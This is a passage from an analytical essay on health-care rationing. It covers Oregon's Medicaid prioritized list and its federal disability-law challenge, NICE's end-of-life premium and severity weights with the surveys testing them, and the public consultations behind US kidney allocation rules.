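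Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by the gain in quality of life. It still used the survey but left out cost. Hadorn's *Oregon priority setting process* contrasts the final method with the textbook rule of dividing each treatment's cost by its benefit. An expensive life-saving operation could now rank high, which brought the list closer to the rule of rescue.

Finally, commissioners went through the list line by line and moved items by hand. Staff thought the commissioners had moved about a quarter of the items. OTA found that 53% of items ended up at least 25 places from where the method had put them, and 24% at least 100 places. Treatment for acute conjunctivitis, an eye infection, rose from 656th to 358th. Treatment for a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease, which many doctors considered untreatable, fell from 166th to 606th.

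Cost affected the ranking again at this stage. Of the 25 treatments that cost $100,000 or more, 15 fell by at least 100 places. The commissioners evidently saw a limit to what should be spent on rescuing a patient, although some of these treatments also had poor results.

The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 of the 709 items. The hand adjustments had moved 30 items above that line and 30 below it.

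### How much public input remained

The survey had little influence on the final order. OTA found that a treatment's category and the commissioners' adjustments mattered much more than the measured gain in quality of life. Federal officials cited an Oregon calculation that showed a somewhat larger effect. Replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 items at least 30 places, and one item would move 161.

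The community meetings may have had more influence, since maternity care and preventive care for children both ranked near the top. But nobody had a procedure for turning what people said into a ranking of categories. Participants had sorted nine types of care into "essential", "very important" and "important", and the organisers did not tabulate the results. The commissioners relied mostly on their own interpretation of what they had heard, and outsiders could not check whether that interpretation was accurate.

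### The federal refusal of August 1992

Oregon needed a waiver of federal Medicaid rules before it could use the list. On 3 August 1992 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused to approve the plan until the state changed it. His department's lawyers found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. They considered this incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act, a 1990 law against discrimination.

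They mainly criticized the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with one as worse than disabled people do, and the commission had noticed this in its own results. Weights based on the survey could therefore count against disabled patients. Under those weights, saving the life of someone who will use a wheelchair afterwards produces 0.627 QALYs a year, compared with 1 for someone who will be in full health.

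The size of that penalty, which became part of a dispute about civil rights, may be partly due to the order of questions in Oregon's survey. The earlier California survey on which it was based had given a weight of only 0.060 to using a wheelchair under one's own control. OTA suggests the gap arose because Oregon compared this problem directly with the best possible health, but measured some other limitations only by how much worse they made an already poor state.

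The lawyers also objected that the commissioners had used "quality of life" and "ability to function" to adjust the list. They asked why the state would cover liver transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis, at line 366, but not for alcoholic cirrhosis, at line 690. They saw no medical reason for the difference and treated alcoholism as a disability. The method had originally ranked the transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 263, so the commissioners had moved it below the coverage cutoff.

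Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal "somewhat questionable" and reports a suspicion that President Bush feared being called the "rationing president" in an election year. The objection to the survey could be right even if the motives for the refusal were political. A ban on any consideration of how well patients can function is harder to defend, because relieving disability is one of the main purposes of medicine.

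The commission removed the survey data. The refusal letter had allowed "a wide range of factors", but DiPrete and Coffman recall being limited to whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. With fewer measurements, commissioners relied even more on their own judgement. According to Bodenheimer, about 85% of items stayed in almost the same place. This could mean that different methods identify the same treatments as important, or that the same people had adjusted both lists to fit their views.

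### The list in use

The Clinton administration approved the revised plan in March 1993, and it began on 1 February 1994. Within three years it had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, and complaints about the list had become rare. One reason is that most treatments below the line did little good. Another is that 87% of patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per person and could pay for uncovered treatments. Reviewers at one health plan followed the rule of rescue when they approved a $75,000 bone marrow transplant of unproven benefit for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour.

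The list saved only about 10% of what it would have cost to cover everything, because many expensive treatments ranked high. The state could not easily cut more, either. When legislators tried to move the line from 581 to 574 in 1997, federal officials let them move it only to 578. Oregon had to control spending partly by restricting who qualified and what it paid doctors, the methods Kitzhaber had wanted to avoid.

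In 2006 the commission adopted a new scoring system with nine categories, weighted from 100 for maternity care down to 1 for "inconsequential care". Commissioners also rated factors such as suffering, healthy years lost and how well a treatment worked, and they used cost only to break ties. Public values had shaped the earlier categories, but the new scores included no weights from surveys.

### Replacing the list

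When federal officials renewed Oregon's waiver in 2022, they gave the state until 1 January 2027 to stop using the ranking to decide coverage. The Health Evidence Review Commission's *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022) presented the change as a move to a different legal authority. The state later announced that it would phase out the list.

Medicaid rules do not let a state refuse a treatment because of its place on a list. In January 2026 federal officials confirmed that Oregon could no longer base decisions on a treatment's position "relative to the funding line", the Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators in February. The line was already of little use for controlling a budget, because since 2012 federal officials have not let Oregon move it in any way that would reduce benefits, according to an Oregon Health Authority fact sheet.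 The funding line remains at line 470 until 31 December 2026.

Some of the organisations that run Medicaid care in Oregon tried to save the list. In COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), members of a group discussing the list's future complain that officials "appeared ignorant of how the system actually worked" and had not properly estimated the effects of replacing the list. *Oregon’s Prioritized List*, testimony submitted to legislators, argues that other states leave more to the policies of individual health plans, which are harder for the public to see.

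The Oregon Health Authority replied that it would change only what federal law required. It supported a 2026 bill to make state law match the federal requirements, but said it would make the changes even if the bill failed. The evidence commission will continue to publish guidance on which treatments to cover, and the authority is considering whether part of the list could still identify care that is not medically necessary. Under the new system, refusals must be based on medical necessity and allow for review of the individual patient's case.

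## Turning survey answers into weights: severity and the end of life at NICE

Oregon began with survey answers and ended up using almost none of them. NICE instead began with an assumption about what the public wanted, and in January 2009 it started giving extra weight to drugs that prolong the lives of dying patients. Researchers then tried to find out whether the public supported this. In 2022 NICE replaced that weight with a broader one for severe illness, which has better support in surveys, though no survey determined its size.

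### The end-of-life premium

Chalkidou (2012), in *Evidence and values*, traces the premium to the very public debate that followed NICE's provisional rejection of an expensive drug in mid-2008. NICE's chair, Michael Rawlins, said the new policy recognised how much people valued the extra time. "We appreciate these extra weeks and months can be very special," he told the BBC, according to The Independent's *Nice eases cancer drug rationing*.

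NICE set out its end-of-life rule in *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009). When a drug cost more per QALY than the top of the normal range, a committee could give its benefits extra weight on three conditions. The patients normally had less than 24 months to live, the drug normally extended their lives by at least three months, and few patients, normally under 7,000, would need it. NICE dropped the third condition in 2016 and accepted prices of around £50,000 per QALY, as Barham reports in *Nice numbers at 20*. The top of the normal range was £30,000, so a dying patient's QALY could count for about 1.7 times as much as another patient's.

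Suppose a drug costs £25,000 and gives a dying patient half a QALY. At Naci's estimate of opportunity cost, the same money would have produced about one and two-thirds QALYs for other patients. Approving the drug makes sense only if you value health for the dying more than three times as highly as health for everyone else. During NICE's consultation, some people objected that there was little evidence society would accept such a trade.

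### Surveys that tested the premium

In *Societal views on NICE, cancer drugs fund and value-based pricing criteria*, Linley and Hughes (2013) asked 4,118 adults in Great Britain to divide fixed funds between different kinds of patient. In one question, the first group would live for 18 months without treatment and the second for 60 months. About two-thirds did not give more to the first group, and the most common choice was an even split. Respondents also did not support special funding for cancer drugs or rare diseases. The Australian survey *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines* repeated the question, and 49.7% split the money evenly.

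People may split money evenly to avoid choosing, so two other teams made respondents choose one option. Rowen, Brazier and colleagues ran a discrete choice experiment with 3,669 people, reported in *Eliciting societal preferences for weighting QALYs according to burden of illness* (2014). Each person saw ten pairs of patient groups, with diagrams showing how long and how well each group would live with and without treatment. For each pair, they said which group the NHS should treat. Respondents generally preferred the larger gain, but they gave as much weight to a group meeting NICE's end-of-life definition as to 3.3 extra QALYs.

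That number is hard to turn into a weight, because the statistical model adds the same bonus whatever the size of the gain. If a dying patient gains half a QALY, the bonus raises the value of that gain to about 3.8 QALYs, a weight of nearly 8. If the patient gains five QALYs, the weight is about 1.7. Most drugs that qualified for the premium were for people with less than two years to live, who rarely gain five QALYs.

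The same respondents seemed much less keen when Rowen and colleagues asked about the principle. Depending on the question, 45% to 60% wanted the NHS to prioritise patients expected to die soon rather than treat everyone alike. But only 12% wanted it to prioritise extending those patients' lives, which was the purpose of NICE's premium. Support was 13% if the patients were at the natural end of their lives and 4% if they would live in very poor health.

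Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2014), in *Valuing health at the end of life*, adapted the design of the diagrams for a survey of 3,969 people in England and Wales. The imaginary patients would live between three months and five years without treatment and gain up to a year with it. Most people based their choices on the size of the gain, and the researchers found little evidence that people wanted to put dying patients first.

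It is unclear why such similar experiments gave opposite results. The range of lifespans can't be the whole explanation. Some of Rowen and colleagues' respondents compared dying patients with people who had decades left, while no patient in the other experiment had more than five years left without treatment. But Rowen and colleagues found an end-of-life preference even in a version where people without the illness would live only five more years. They also worried that 1,422 respondents had misunderstood the task. These respondents had at least once chosen a group that would end up with more lifetime health but had less need and less to gain, perhaps because they picked the patient they would rather be. The end-of-life preference remained when the researchers left them out.

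Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2018) reviewed 23 studies in a paper also called *Valuing health at the end of life*. Eight studies supported an end-of-life premium, 11 did not, and four were mixed or inconclusive. The British studies on the whole did not support it.

Whether a study supported a premium seems to depend on how it asked the question. Three of the four studies that asked what people would pay supported one, but they mostly asked about extending the respondent's own life. Someone about to die has little other use for money and may offer nearly all of it for a few more weeks, whereas money from a shared budget could still help other patients. Shah and colleagues calculate that, of the reviewed studies in which people made decisions on behalf of society, five supported a premium and eight did not.

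The patient's age matters too. In one small study in the review, 23 people chose among six candidates for a kidney. Once they learned that the patient closest to death was also the oldest, none chose that patient. End-of-life drugs mostly go to older people, so a survey that leaves out age may overstate support for funding them.

NICE's premium also applied only to drugs that extended life. Only three studies in the review directly compared longer life with better quality of life for dying patients, and in two of them people preferred better quality. So even the evidence in favour of helping the dying gives little support to NICE's rule.

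The mixed results may reflect real moral disagreement, as *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* suggests. In one British study, researchers asked people to sort statements by how much they agreed with them, and found three viewpoints. The first is that terminal illness is not a special case. The second emphasises patients' right to choose life-extending treatment, and the third allows extra spending on the dying if others do not lose too much as a result. If the public is divided like this, a more precise survey would measure the division better but would not produce a weight that most people accept.

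### Firmer support for severity

Surveys agree more about severe illness in general. Linley and Hughes' respondents favoured treating severe diseases, as did the Australians. Shah and colleagues cite two earlier reviews that found an overall preference for the severely ill, though the studies they covered mostly described severity as poor quality of life. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) reports that NICE's earlier review of its methods found limited evidence of public support for the end-of-life premium and stronger evidence of support for giving priority to severe illness.

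The evidence on severity is weaker than it looks, because researchers define severity differently. Rowen and colleagues defined it as the number of future QALYs a patient loses through illness. In a practice question where two groups differed only in that loss, just 50.8% chose the group that would lose more. In the main model, each QALY lost was worth only 0.04 of a QALY gained, so losing ten more QALYs to an illness counted for less than gaining half a QALY. People who say they favour the severely ill do not always recognise from a diagram which group is more severely ill. *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, another British choice experiment, found that people gave priority to conditions with no other treatment but not to conditions that shorten life.

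NICE had also asked its Citizens Council, whose members voted 24 to 2 in January 2008 that NICE should take severity into account. The NICE Citizens Council reported that all 24 wanted committees to consider severity alongside the other evidence, not build it into the QALY calculation. They thought that the QALY already reflected severity to some extent, and that weights, which NICE added fourteen years later, would make decisions harder for outsiders to understand.

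### How the severity modifier works

The severity modifier replaced the end-of-life premium in 2022. NICE compares the future QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those of people of the same age and sex in the general population:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

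| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 QALYs | Under 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to under 18 QALYs | 0.85 to under 0.95 |
| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 0.95 or more |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

Suppose patients would have expected 15 more QALYs without their illness but can expect only 1.5 with it. They lose 13.5 QALYs, or 90%, so both measures give a weight of 1.2. A new drug that costs £18,000 more than current care and adds half a QALY costs £36,000 per QALY. With the weight, the half QALY counts as 0.6, so the cost falls to £30,000 per QALY. That moves the drug from just above NICE's present threshold range to the middle of it.

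Now suppose an illness cuts older patients' expected QALYs from 10 to 0.4. They lose 9.6, which is too few for extra weight on the absolute measure. But this is 96% of the 10 they would have had, so the proportional measure gives a weight of 1.7.

The absolute measure can also give a weight of 1.7 on its own, though less often than readers might expect from the table, because NICE discounts future health, counting it for less the further away it is. At NICE's usual rate of 3.5% a year, 50 years in full health are worth about 23.5 QALYs today, and 31 years are worth about 18.7. An illness that causes death after 31 healthy years instead of 50 therefore has a shortfall of less than 5 QALYs and gets no extra weight. Without discounting, the shortfall would be 19 QALYs, which is enough for the 1.7 weight. An illness that cuts a young child's discounted QALYs from 24 to 5 does get that weight,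 because the child loses 19 QALYs, although this is only 79% of the total.

### Which ages each measure favours

People can lose many QALYs only if they have many left, so the absolute measure favours the young. By about 62, the average person has fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so they normally cannot qualify on this measure at all. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, 2026) applied the new rule to NICE's decisions from before 2022. Every patient group with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs had a starting age below 20.

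The proportional measure treats losing 2 of 4 remaining QALYs as equal to losing 20 of 40, as *Severity and death* explains. This lets older patients qualify for extra weight. In NICE's past decisions, the average proportional shortfall was about 0.55 for patients under 40 and highest soon after 60. For the 1.2 weight, the absolute measure is easier to meet up to about age 55, and the proportional measure is easier after that. For the 1.7 weight, the proportional measure becomes easier at about 48.

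Norway uses the absolute measure and the Netherlands the proportional one, according to *Quantifying Disease Severity in Health Technology Assessment in Japan*. NICE uses both, which avoids choosing between young and old patients but makes its rule harder to explain. The absolute measure also gives young people some of the priority they would get under the fair innings argument, which most of the Citizens Council rejected in 2003 as a reason for extra generosity. It is only a rough substitute for that argument because both shortfall measures count only future health, so someone who has been ill since birth gets no more weight than someone with the same prospects who fell ill last week.

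### Where 1.2 and 1.7 came from

NICE chose the weights and cut-offs so that the modifier would cost about as much as the premium it replaced and other patients would not lose more care. It did not take these numbers from a survey. NICE also needs the health department's agreement for any change of method that raises spending.

To find a suitable rule, NICE worked out how much extra weight past decisions had received on average. In an extended set of 464 decisions from 2009 to 2021, 17.5% had met the end-of-life criteria. Treating each of these as having a weight of 1.7 gives an average of

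1 + (0.175 × 0.7) = 1.122

Under the severity modifier, 29.3% of the same decisions would have had a weight of 1.2 and 8.2% a weight of 1.7, for an average of

1 + (0.293 × 0.2) + (0.082 × 0.7) = 1.116

The averages are close, but many other rules would have matched as well. For example, giving every qualifying decision a weight of 1.31 would also have produced an average of 1.116. Keeping spending level therefore limits the total extra weight but doesn't determine how to divide it. That total came from the end-of-life premium, which most of the British surveys had not supported.

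Wailoo and colleagues tested whether the modifier had worked as planned by comparing those 464 decisions with 91 made under the new rule up to August 2024. The average weight in the new decisions was 1.125, not significantly different from 1.116. NICE funded the study and employs four of its six authors, who had access to confidential data unavailable to outsiders.

The result is reassuring but not conclusive. NICE estimates that it would need more than 400 new decisions to detect a difference of 0.05. It also estimates that the old premium would have given the 91 new decisions an average weight of 1.169, because more of them involved dying patients, though it thinks this figure is probably too high. The modifier has therefore matched the average weight NICE gave in the past, but perhaps not the weight the old premium would have given to the new decisions. Of the 22 decisions that would probably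 have met the old criteria, 14 received a weight of 1.2, seven received 1.7 and one received no extra weight. NICE still approved the drug in 20 of the 22.

The drug makers' trade body argued that NICE was using the modifier less than expected. The trade body averaged by topic, while NICE averages by decision, and one topic can include several decisions about different groups of patients. When NICE averaged by topic, the average fell from 1.157 under the premium to 1.102 under the modifier. NICE prefers to count decisions because it designed the modifier that way. Neither method accounts for how many patients receive each drug, so neither can show whether spending stayed level.

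### The industry-funded survey

The trade body also paid for a survey of 997 people in England and Wales, reported in *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024). On average, respondents thought a condition was "severe" if patients lost about 50% of their future health and "very severe" if they lost about 65%, compared with NICE's cut-offs of 85% and 95%. The researchers then used person trade-offs to compare more severely ill groups with one that would lose 20% of its future health. The median weight rose with severity until it levelled off at 1.75, for groups that would lose about 65%.

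*Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, the journal article on the study, appeared in June 2026 and uses 990 complete responses. In a report on the same study, the Office of Health Economics concludes that NICE needs to reassess its criteria if it wants them to match public preferences.

Drug companies would benefit from lower cut-offs, and two of the six people who presented the 2024 results worked for the trade body. After its 2025 public dialogue, NICE recommended that public values, rather than the priorities of groups with financial interests, guide decisions about the modifier. The funding is a reason to check the survey carefully, but it does not show that respondents' answers were wrong.

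NICE's more substantial objection is that extra weight is meant to be exceptional, and more than a third of decisions already receive it. Across all 91 decisions under the new rule, the average proportional shortfall was 0.64, almost where the survey's weights level off. If NICE adopted the survey's cut-offs, a large share of new drugs would probably qualify for the top weight. The NHS would then pay more for new drugs in general, and some of the money would come from services for people who are just as ill. Respondents compared severely ill patients with patients who had lost little health, rather than new drugs with the care they displace.

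The researchers warn that their results on absolute shortfall are not comparable with NICE's cut-offs, because NICE discounts future QALYs. They also want to know whether people would answer differently about older or younger patients.

One result suggests that NICE gives the most extreme cases too much weight. In the 2024 analysis, the median weight at a shortfall of 95% was lower than both the median at 85% and NICE's 1.7. Respondents may have thought that patients who lose nearly everything have little left to save, even though a person trade-off is supposed to hold the benefit constant. A gradual rise in weight, starting at a smaller shortfall, would fit the survey better than NICE's jump from 1.2 to 1.7.

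### New health-state values and the official study

NICE's cut-offs also make the weights sensitive to how it measures health. The health-state values it adopted in August 2026 place many illnesses nearer to full health, which can make patients' losses look smaller. In *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) recalculated 39 past decisions and found that only one would receive a different weight. That decision concerned nusinersen, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, for patients whose disease starts later. Their absolute shortfall fell from 18.6 to 14.8 QALYs, which reduced the weight from 1.7 to 1.2.

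Shortfalls fell most for young patients. The absolute shortfall rose slightly in every cancer case, because the new values also raise the number of QALYs that healthy people can expect. Among 18 further decisions, chosen because they had extra weight or were close to a cut-off, the proportional shortfall for a bowel cancer drug fell from 0.953 to 0.948, which cut its weight from 1.7 to 1.2. A drug that costs £51,000 per QALY is treated as if it cost £30,000 with the higher weight and £42,500 with the lower one, so a difference of half a percentage point in the shortfall could decide whether patients receive it.

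NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger survey, and its main phase began in January 2026. The researchers will collect numerical preferences that could inform the weights, and use interviews or similar methods to understand people's reasons. They expect to finish by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). NICE wants them to test whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values, and how far priority depends on the kind of health that patients lose or gain. In earlier work for NICE, researchers had recommended using several elicitation methods and looking for broad agreement between them rather than a precise number.

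NICE could use the survey results to move the cut-offs or smooth out the jumps between weights without spending more. If the results show that the public wants much larger weights, NICE will still need the health department's agreement to adopt them.

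## Consulting on a draft rule: age and US kidney allocation

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, must by law let the public comment on its criteria. In 2003 the network's board ordered a review of the rule for kidneys from deceased donors. The kidney committee held hearings and two forums and published three drafts for comment before a new rule took effect in December 2014. Each successive draft did less to increase the years that recipients would live, as patients, transplant centres and finally a federal agency objected.

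The old rule had once given more priority to close tissue matches, but as better anti-rejection drugs made matching less important, it came to rank patients mainly by time on the waiting list. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), many kidneys that could have lasted for decades therefore went to people who would not live that long. Younger patients often received kidneys that failed early, so they rejoined the list, which had grown to 92,696 people by July 2012.

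### Life years from transplant

The committee's first answer was a score called life years from transplant, or LYFT:

LYFT = expected years of life with a transplant − expected years of life on dialysis

OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) gives the example of a 55-year-old with diabetes who could expect to live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 without one, a difference that gives a LYFT of 3.6. The full calculation multiplied each year on dialysis by 0.8, because patients report a lower quality of life on dialysis. If the new kidney failed a year before the patient died, the score would be (6.6 + 0.8) − (4.0 × 0.8), or 4.2. LYFT is therefore close to the QALYs that a transplant adds.

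Ranking patients by LYFT alone would have left many with little chance of a kidney. Patients and others also told the committee that people with low scores might lose hope if their priority never rose. The committee therefore combined LYFT with time on dialysis, in proportions that depended on the kidney:

score = LYFT × 0.8 × (1 − D) + years on dialysis × (0.8 × D + 0.2) + points for being hard to match

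D measures the quality of the kidney, from 0 for those likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. Suppose patient A would gain ten years and has spent two on dialysis, while patient B would gain four years and has spent eight on dialysis. Neither is hard to match. For the best kidney, A scores 8.4 and B scores 4.8. For a kidney in the middle of the scale, A scores 5.2 and B scores 6.4. For the worst kidney, A scores 2 and B scores 8. The best kidneys would have gone to the patients who would gain the most years, and time on dialysis would have counted for more as kidney quality fell.

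### The forums of 2007 and 2009

The committee held the first forum in Dallas in February 2007. The next morning's Chicago Tribune quoted Norma Knowles, a patient with polycystic kidney disease, which usually causes kidney failure in a person's fifties (Transplant Headquarters, 2007). She asked who could say that an older person's five years were "any less important than a younger person's nine years". Knowles was objecting to counting years at all, so a more accurate formula could not have answered her objection. The Sun Journal (2007) reported that some transplant experts also thought the plan unfair.

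Transplant centres complained, more practically, that LYFT would make it hard to predict which patients were likely to get a kidney soon. It used 17 variables, some of them about the donor, so a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next. Centres with long lists need to make this prediction because they keep medical tests up to date only for patients who are likely to get a kidney soon. Surgeons did not agree on the principle either. *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues' response to the 2008 document, found no clear agreement that LYFT should be the main criterion.

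Opposition was strong at the second forum, in St Louis in January 2009. The participants included the American Association of Kidney Patients, the National Kidney Foundation and several professional societies. Some recommended matching patients to donors by age, a much simpler method. When OPTN later explained why it had dropped LYFT, it cited complexity and the difficulty for transplant centres, not the patients' view that the score undervalued older people. The committee may have found that view less persuasive, but practical complaints are also easier to act on because fixing them doesn't require deciding whose life years matter.

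The committee examined six alternatives in August 2009 and decided to pursue a combination of two, as Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues (2010) describe in *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting*.

### The 2011 proposal

The committee published the combined plan as a concept document and took comments from 15 February to 1 April 2011. OPTN (2011) summarised its two rules for the board:

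- For 20% of kidneys, those likely to last longest, the patients expected to live longest after a transplant would come first.
- For the other 80%, patients no more than 15 years older or younger than the donor would come first.

A kidney from a 45-year-old would go first to someone aged 30 to 60. Patients outside that age range could still receive it. In the version that Wolfe and colleagues simulated, if no local patient in the range accepted the kidney, the network offered it to other local patients before offering it further away.

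*Kidney Transplantation Committee Update*, a presentation to the board by the committee's chair, John Friedewald (2011), forecasts a gain of 15,223 life years for each year's transplants. This figure counts all the years recipients would live after their transplants. Younger people also tend to live longer on dialysis, so giving them more of the kidneys raises the total by more than the transplants themselves add. The presentation also forecasts 5,112 "extra years", which seems to be the gain over staying on dialysis. If so, this second figure is the better measure of how much the plan would have helped patients.

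Professional groups mostly liked the first rule. The American Society of Nephrology (ASN) strongly endorsed matching kidneys and patients by expected survival, but wanted the concept document to add a principle that similar patients should receive similar treatment. The MDedge editorial *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* described the plan as much better than LYFT but noted that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones. The 15-year band caused the most concern.

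### The legal objection

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 forbids federally funded programmes from discriminating by age, with some exceptions. One exception lets a programme use age as a stand-in for something it needs to know but cannot practically measure in each person. In August 2011 the committee learned that the 15-year band might not qualify.

Accounts differ on who objected. In KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, Friedewald says it was the Department of Justice. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) names the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services. Eidelson's account is better supported because it relies on the committee's November 2011 report to its board, which records advice from a representative of the health department. Friedewald was speaking about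 a year after that report. The committee may also have heard from the Justice Department, but its 2012 proposal mentions only "legal experts".

The committee dropped age matching but kept the part of its plan that used expected survival. According to its report, a patient 16 years older than the donor is not very different medically from one who is 14 years older, so the age band looked arbitrary. The committee accepted using age to estimate survival because age stands in for conditions, such as heart disease, that the network's database does not record.

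### The rule adopted in 2013

Under the new rule, the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival get priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. Patients who are extremely hard to match, past organ donors and local children still come ahead of them. For most other kidneys, waiting time remains the main factor, and it now counts from the start of dialysis even if the patient joined the list later. The committee expected this to help patients from ethnic minorities, who often join the list late. For the kidneys likely to fail soonest, the network searches a wider area for patients willing to accept one in return for a shorter wait.

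The survival score uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. For a patient over 25 without diabetes or an earlier transplant, it is

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1), plus 0.130 if the patient is not yet on dialysis

A lower score means longer expected survival. A 50-year-old who has not started dialysis scores 1.305, and a 40-year-old who has been on it for five years scores 1.269. Both were just inside the best 20% when the committee tested the formula. If neither is on dialysis, a 25-year-old with diabetes scores about the same as a 44-year-old without it. The score therefore does not follow the fair innings argument, under which the 25-year-old would come first.

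The score correctly ranks which of two patients will live longer about 69% of the time. Adding every other available measurement would raise this only to about 71%. OPTN accepted this accuracy because it would use the score only to divide patients into two large groups. That is reasonable for patients far from the dividing line, but an unreliable estimate can determine whether those close to it get priority for the best kidneys.

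### What the comments changed

The formal comment period ran from September to December 2012. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) records 225 responses, with 121 in favour, 96 against and eight without an opinion. Of the opponents, 43 were worried about older patients' access and 29 about patients with polycystic kidney disease. Nine of the network's 11 regions supported the proposal as it stood, one wanted amendments and one opposed it.

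Patients with polycystic kidney disease had a good argument against a score based largely on age. They usually need a transplant late in life but tend to have fewer other illnesses than other patients of the same age, so such a score may underestimate how long they will live. Those aged 50 to 64 were forecast to receive 412 transplants a year, down from 475 in 2010. LYFT had included their diagnosis among its 17 variables. The committee had cut the list to four after complaints about complexity and now refused to put the diagnosis back.

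On age, the committee replied that the rule had no hard cut-off and that even a 50-year-old could be in the favoured group. The slide version of OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) shows how often that happened:

| Age | Share of waiting adults | Share of age group in the favoured fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 2.8% | 96.7% |
| 26–35 | 8.4% | 80.6% |
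| 36–45 | 16.3% | 43.8% |
| 46–55 | 25.4% | 10.1% |
| 56 and over | 46.2% | 0% |

Patients over 55, who made up nearly half the adults on the list, could not qualify however healthy they were. The committee's reply described the rule's wording accurately but gave older patients little reason to feel reassured.

A better defence was that the committee had already given up a great deal for older patients. In *The Kidney Allocation System*, Friedewald, Samana and colleagues (2013) compare the options it had considered:

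| Option | Forecast gain in life years | Share of transplants to people 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT, with kidneys shared locally | 25,794 | 29% |
| The 2011 plan | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching alone | 14,044 | 45% |
| The rule adopted in 2013 | 8,380 | 52% |

People over 50 made up 63% of the waiting list, and the committee called giving them 52% of transplants "a fair compromise". The table is probably more reliable on the direction of the trade-off than on its exact size. In Friedewald's 2011 presentation, an earlier version of the survival rule without age matching was forecast to gain 18,540 life years, more than twice the forecast for the final rule. The simulations also assumed that doctors and patients would keep listing candidates and accepting kidneys as before. If doctors began to accept lower-quality kidneys for older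 patients more readily, for example, those patients could do better than forecast.

The committee could not determine from the comments whether 52% was the right share. The comments showed that many older patients and their representatives objected, but nobody had asked a sample of the public how many life years it would give up to protect older people's access, so the committee chose the balance itself. A person trade-off survey could have measured the public's preference, though the result would have depended on how the question was worded.

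The committee sent the survival score to the board unchanged, but comments had more effect on technical matters. The draft had required every patient to state the lowest quality of kidney they would accept. Commenters pointed out that doctors were still learning the new quality scale and could hardly explain it to patients, so the committee kept the requirement only for the kidneys likely to fail soonest. It also removed a fixed laboratory limit that determined which patients with blood type B could receive certain type A kidneys.

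### Whether the new rule differs from age matching

Eidelson doubts that dropping the 15-year band removed the problem. Both plans use age to estimate how long someone will live, and both draw arbitrary lines between patients. Under the survival score, some patients will miss a better kidney because they are a year older than an almost medically identical patient who gets it. The score may predict survival better than age alone, but any improvement comes mainly from the other factors, so the improvement cannot justify including age. He suggests that officials accepted the score because age looks more medical beside diabetes and dialysis, which would be a "triumph of form over substance".

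He also thinks the law overlooks a second kind of wrong. The Act addresses whether age is a sensible means to a programme's ends, but a sensible rule can still imply that some people matter less. When the US Environmental Protection Agency, in two analyses, valued the lives of people over 70 at about two-fifths less than other lives, older protesters came to a meeting wearing price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". Few of them would have denied having fewer years left. Eidelson accepts that using age indirectly might be less insulting, and that officials may have preferred the score for that reason.

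He is right that the two plans rest on the same principle, but the final rule disadvantages older patients less. The age band would have governed 80% of kidneys, while the survival score affects about 20%, and older people's forecast share of transplants was higher under the final rule. Age matching was arguably less insulting to older people, though. It would have put a 70-year-old ahead of a 30-year-old for a kidney from a 65-year-old donor, so each age group would have had first claim on some kidneys. The survival score gives younger adults first claim on the best kidneys and gives older adults no such priority for any others. The legal advice thus led to a rule that mentions age less than age matching did but uses it to favor only younger adults.

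### The 2022 exercise

The 2013 rule still sorts patients into categories, so someone just outside the favoured fifth gets none of the priority given to someone just inside it. OPTN next planned to replace the categories with a single score that adds up points for each relevant attribute of a patient. To help set the weights, it invited people to compare eight attributes in pairs on its website between January and March 2022, using the analytic hierarchy process.

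*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports results from 431 participants. Transplant hospital staff made up 65%, other professionals 25%, patients (a group that included recipients' relatives) 10%, and the general public and others 1%, or about four people. Larkin warns the committee that this "is not a public opinion survey". The report also gives results that weight the six participant groups equally, but about four people then have as much influence as about 280 hospital staff.

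Medical urgency ranked first and living near the donor hospital ranked last. Participants also prioritized a child, or a patient who was extremely hard to match, over a patient whose expected survival made them an excellent match for a long-lasting kidney. This suggests that they were less enthusiastic about survival matching than the committee had been ten years earlier.

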